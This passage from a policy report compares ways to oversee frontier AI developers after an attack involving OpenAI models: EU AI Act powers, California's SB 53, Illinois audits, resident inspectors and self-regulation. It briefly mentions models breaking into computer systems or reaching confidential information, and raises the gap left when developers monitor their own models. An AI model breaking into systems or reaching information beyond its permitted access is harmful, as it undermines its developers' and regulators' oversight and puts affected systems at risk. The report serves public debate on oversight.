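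The figure of 210 would not carry over to AI. One press release saved OSHA that many inspections because many other employers read it and changed their behaviour. If a regulator publicised a fine against OpenAI, perhaps six other covered developers could learn from it. With so few companies, publicity saves fewer inspections, and the inspections are cheaper to carry out anyway. Publicity might still help in another way, because AI developers compete hard for staff and have employees who care about safety.

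### Europe, auditors and the current proposals

The European AI Office has the broadest powers over frontier developers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

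Europe's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days, even if nobody is hurt. However, the Commission was not due to gain its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack, so any record of how it uses them is at most four months old. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, and one of the models in the attack was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover that model.

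| Arrangement | Access to unpublished material | Power to make a developer stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Short reports and risk summaries that the developer writes | None in the law itself; the attorney general can sue for penalties | In force |
| California's general consumer and nuisance laws | By subpoena, which a company may resist | Through a court order | In use against OpenAI |
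| EU AI Act | Documents and the models themselves | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Enforcement powers due since August |
| Illinois's annual audits | An auditor whom the developer hires | None | Due to start in 2028 |
| Resident inspectors | Everything the inspectors can find on site | Depends on the law; the nuclear regulator can shut a plant | Not used for AI |

Illinois's auditors will see more than a watchdog can, but the developer chooses and pays them, which can make their reports less honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution and the auditors routinely reported figures just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from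 a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy most of this cheaply, though a yearly audit would still be a poor way to catch an attack that lasts two and a half days.

The Trump administration has so far preferred self-regulation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that in early October developers were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework that the president had laid out. A standards body run by developers could write better technical rules than most legislatures and revise them faster. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had the backing of a federal agency that could close a plant. Without such backing, a developers' body would have to rely on its members' willingness to criticise one another. Duball also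 mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers, so the federal government may be getting more involved.

OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 addresses what went wrong in July. It would require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. This would fill a gap, since SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they approach the risks of internal use. But OpenAI would still be monitoring its own models, and the state would need a right of access or another subpoena to find out whether the monitoring worked.

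Federal examiners could cover every developer in the country, which would be simpler than having several states investigate the same company in turn, but Congress would have to create them. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that a comprehensive AI bill is still before Congress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, citing its past gridlock on AI and data protection. If a federal law overrode the states' powers without creating examiners, the next attack might have no investigator like the one who learned about the 80 incidents.
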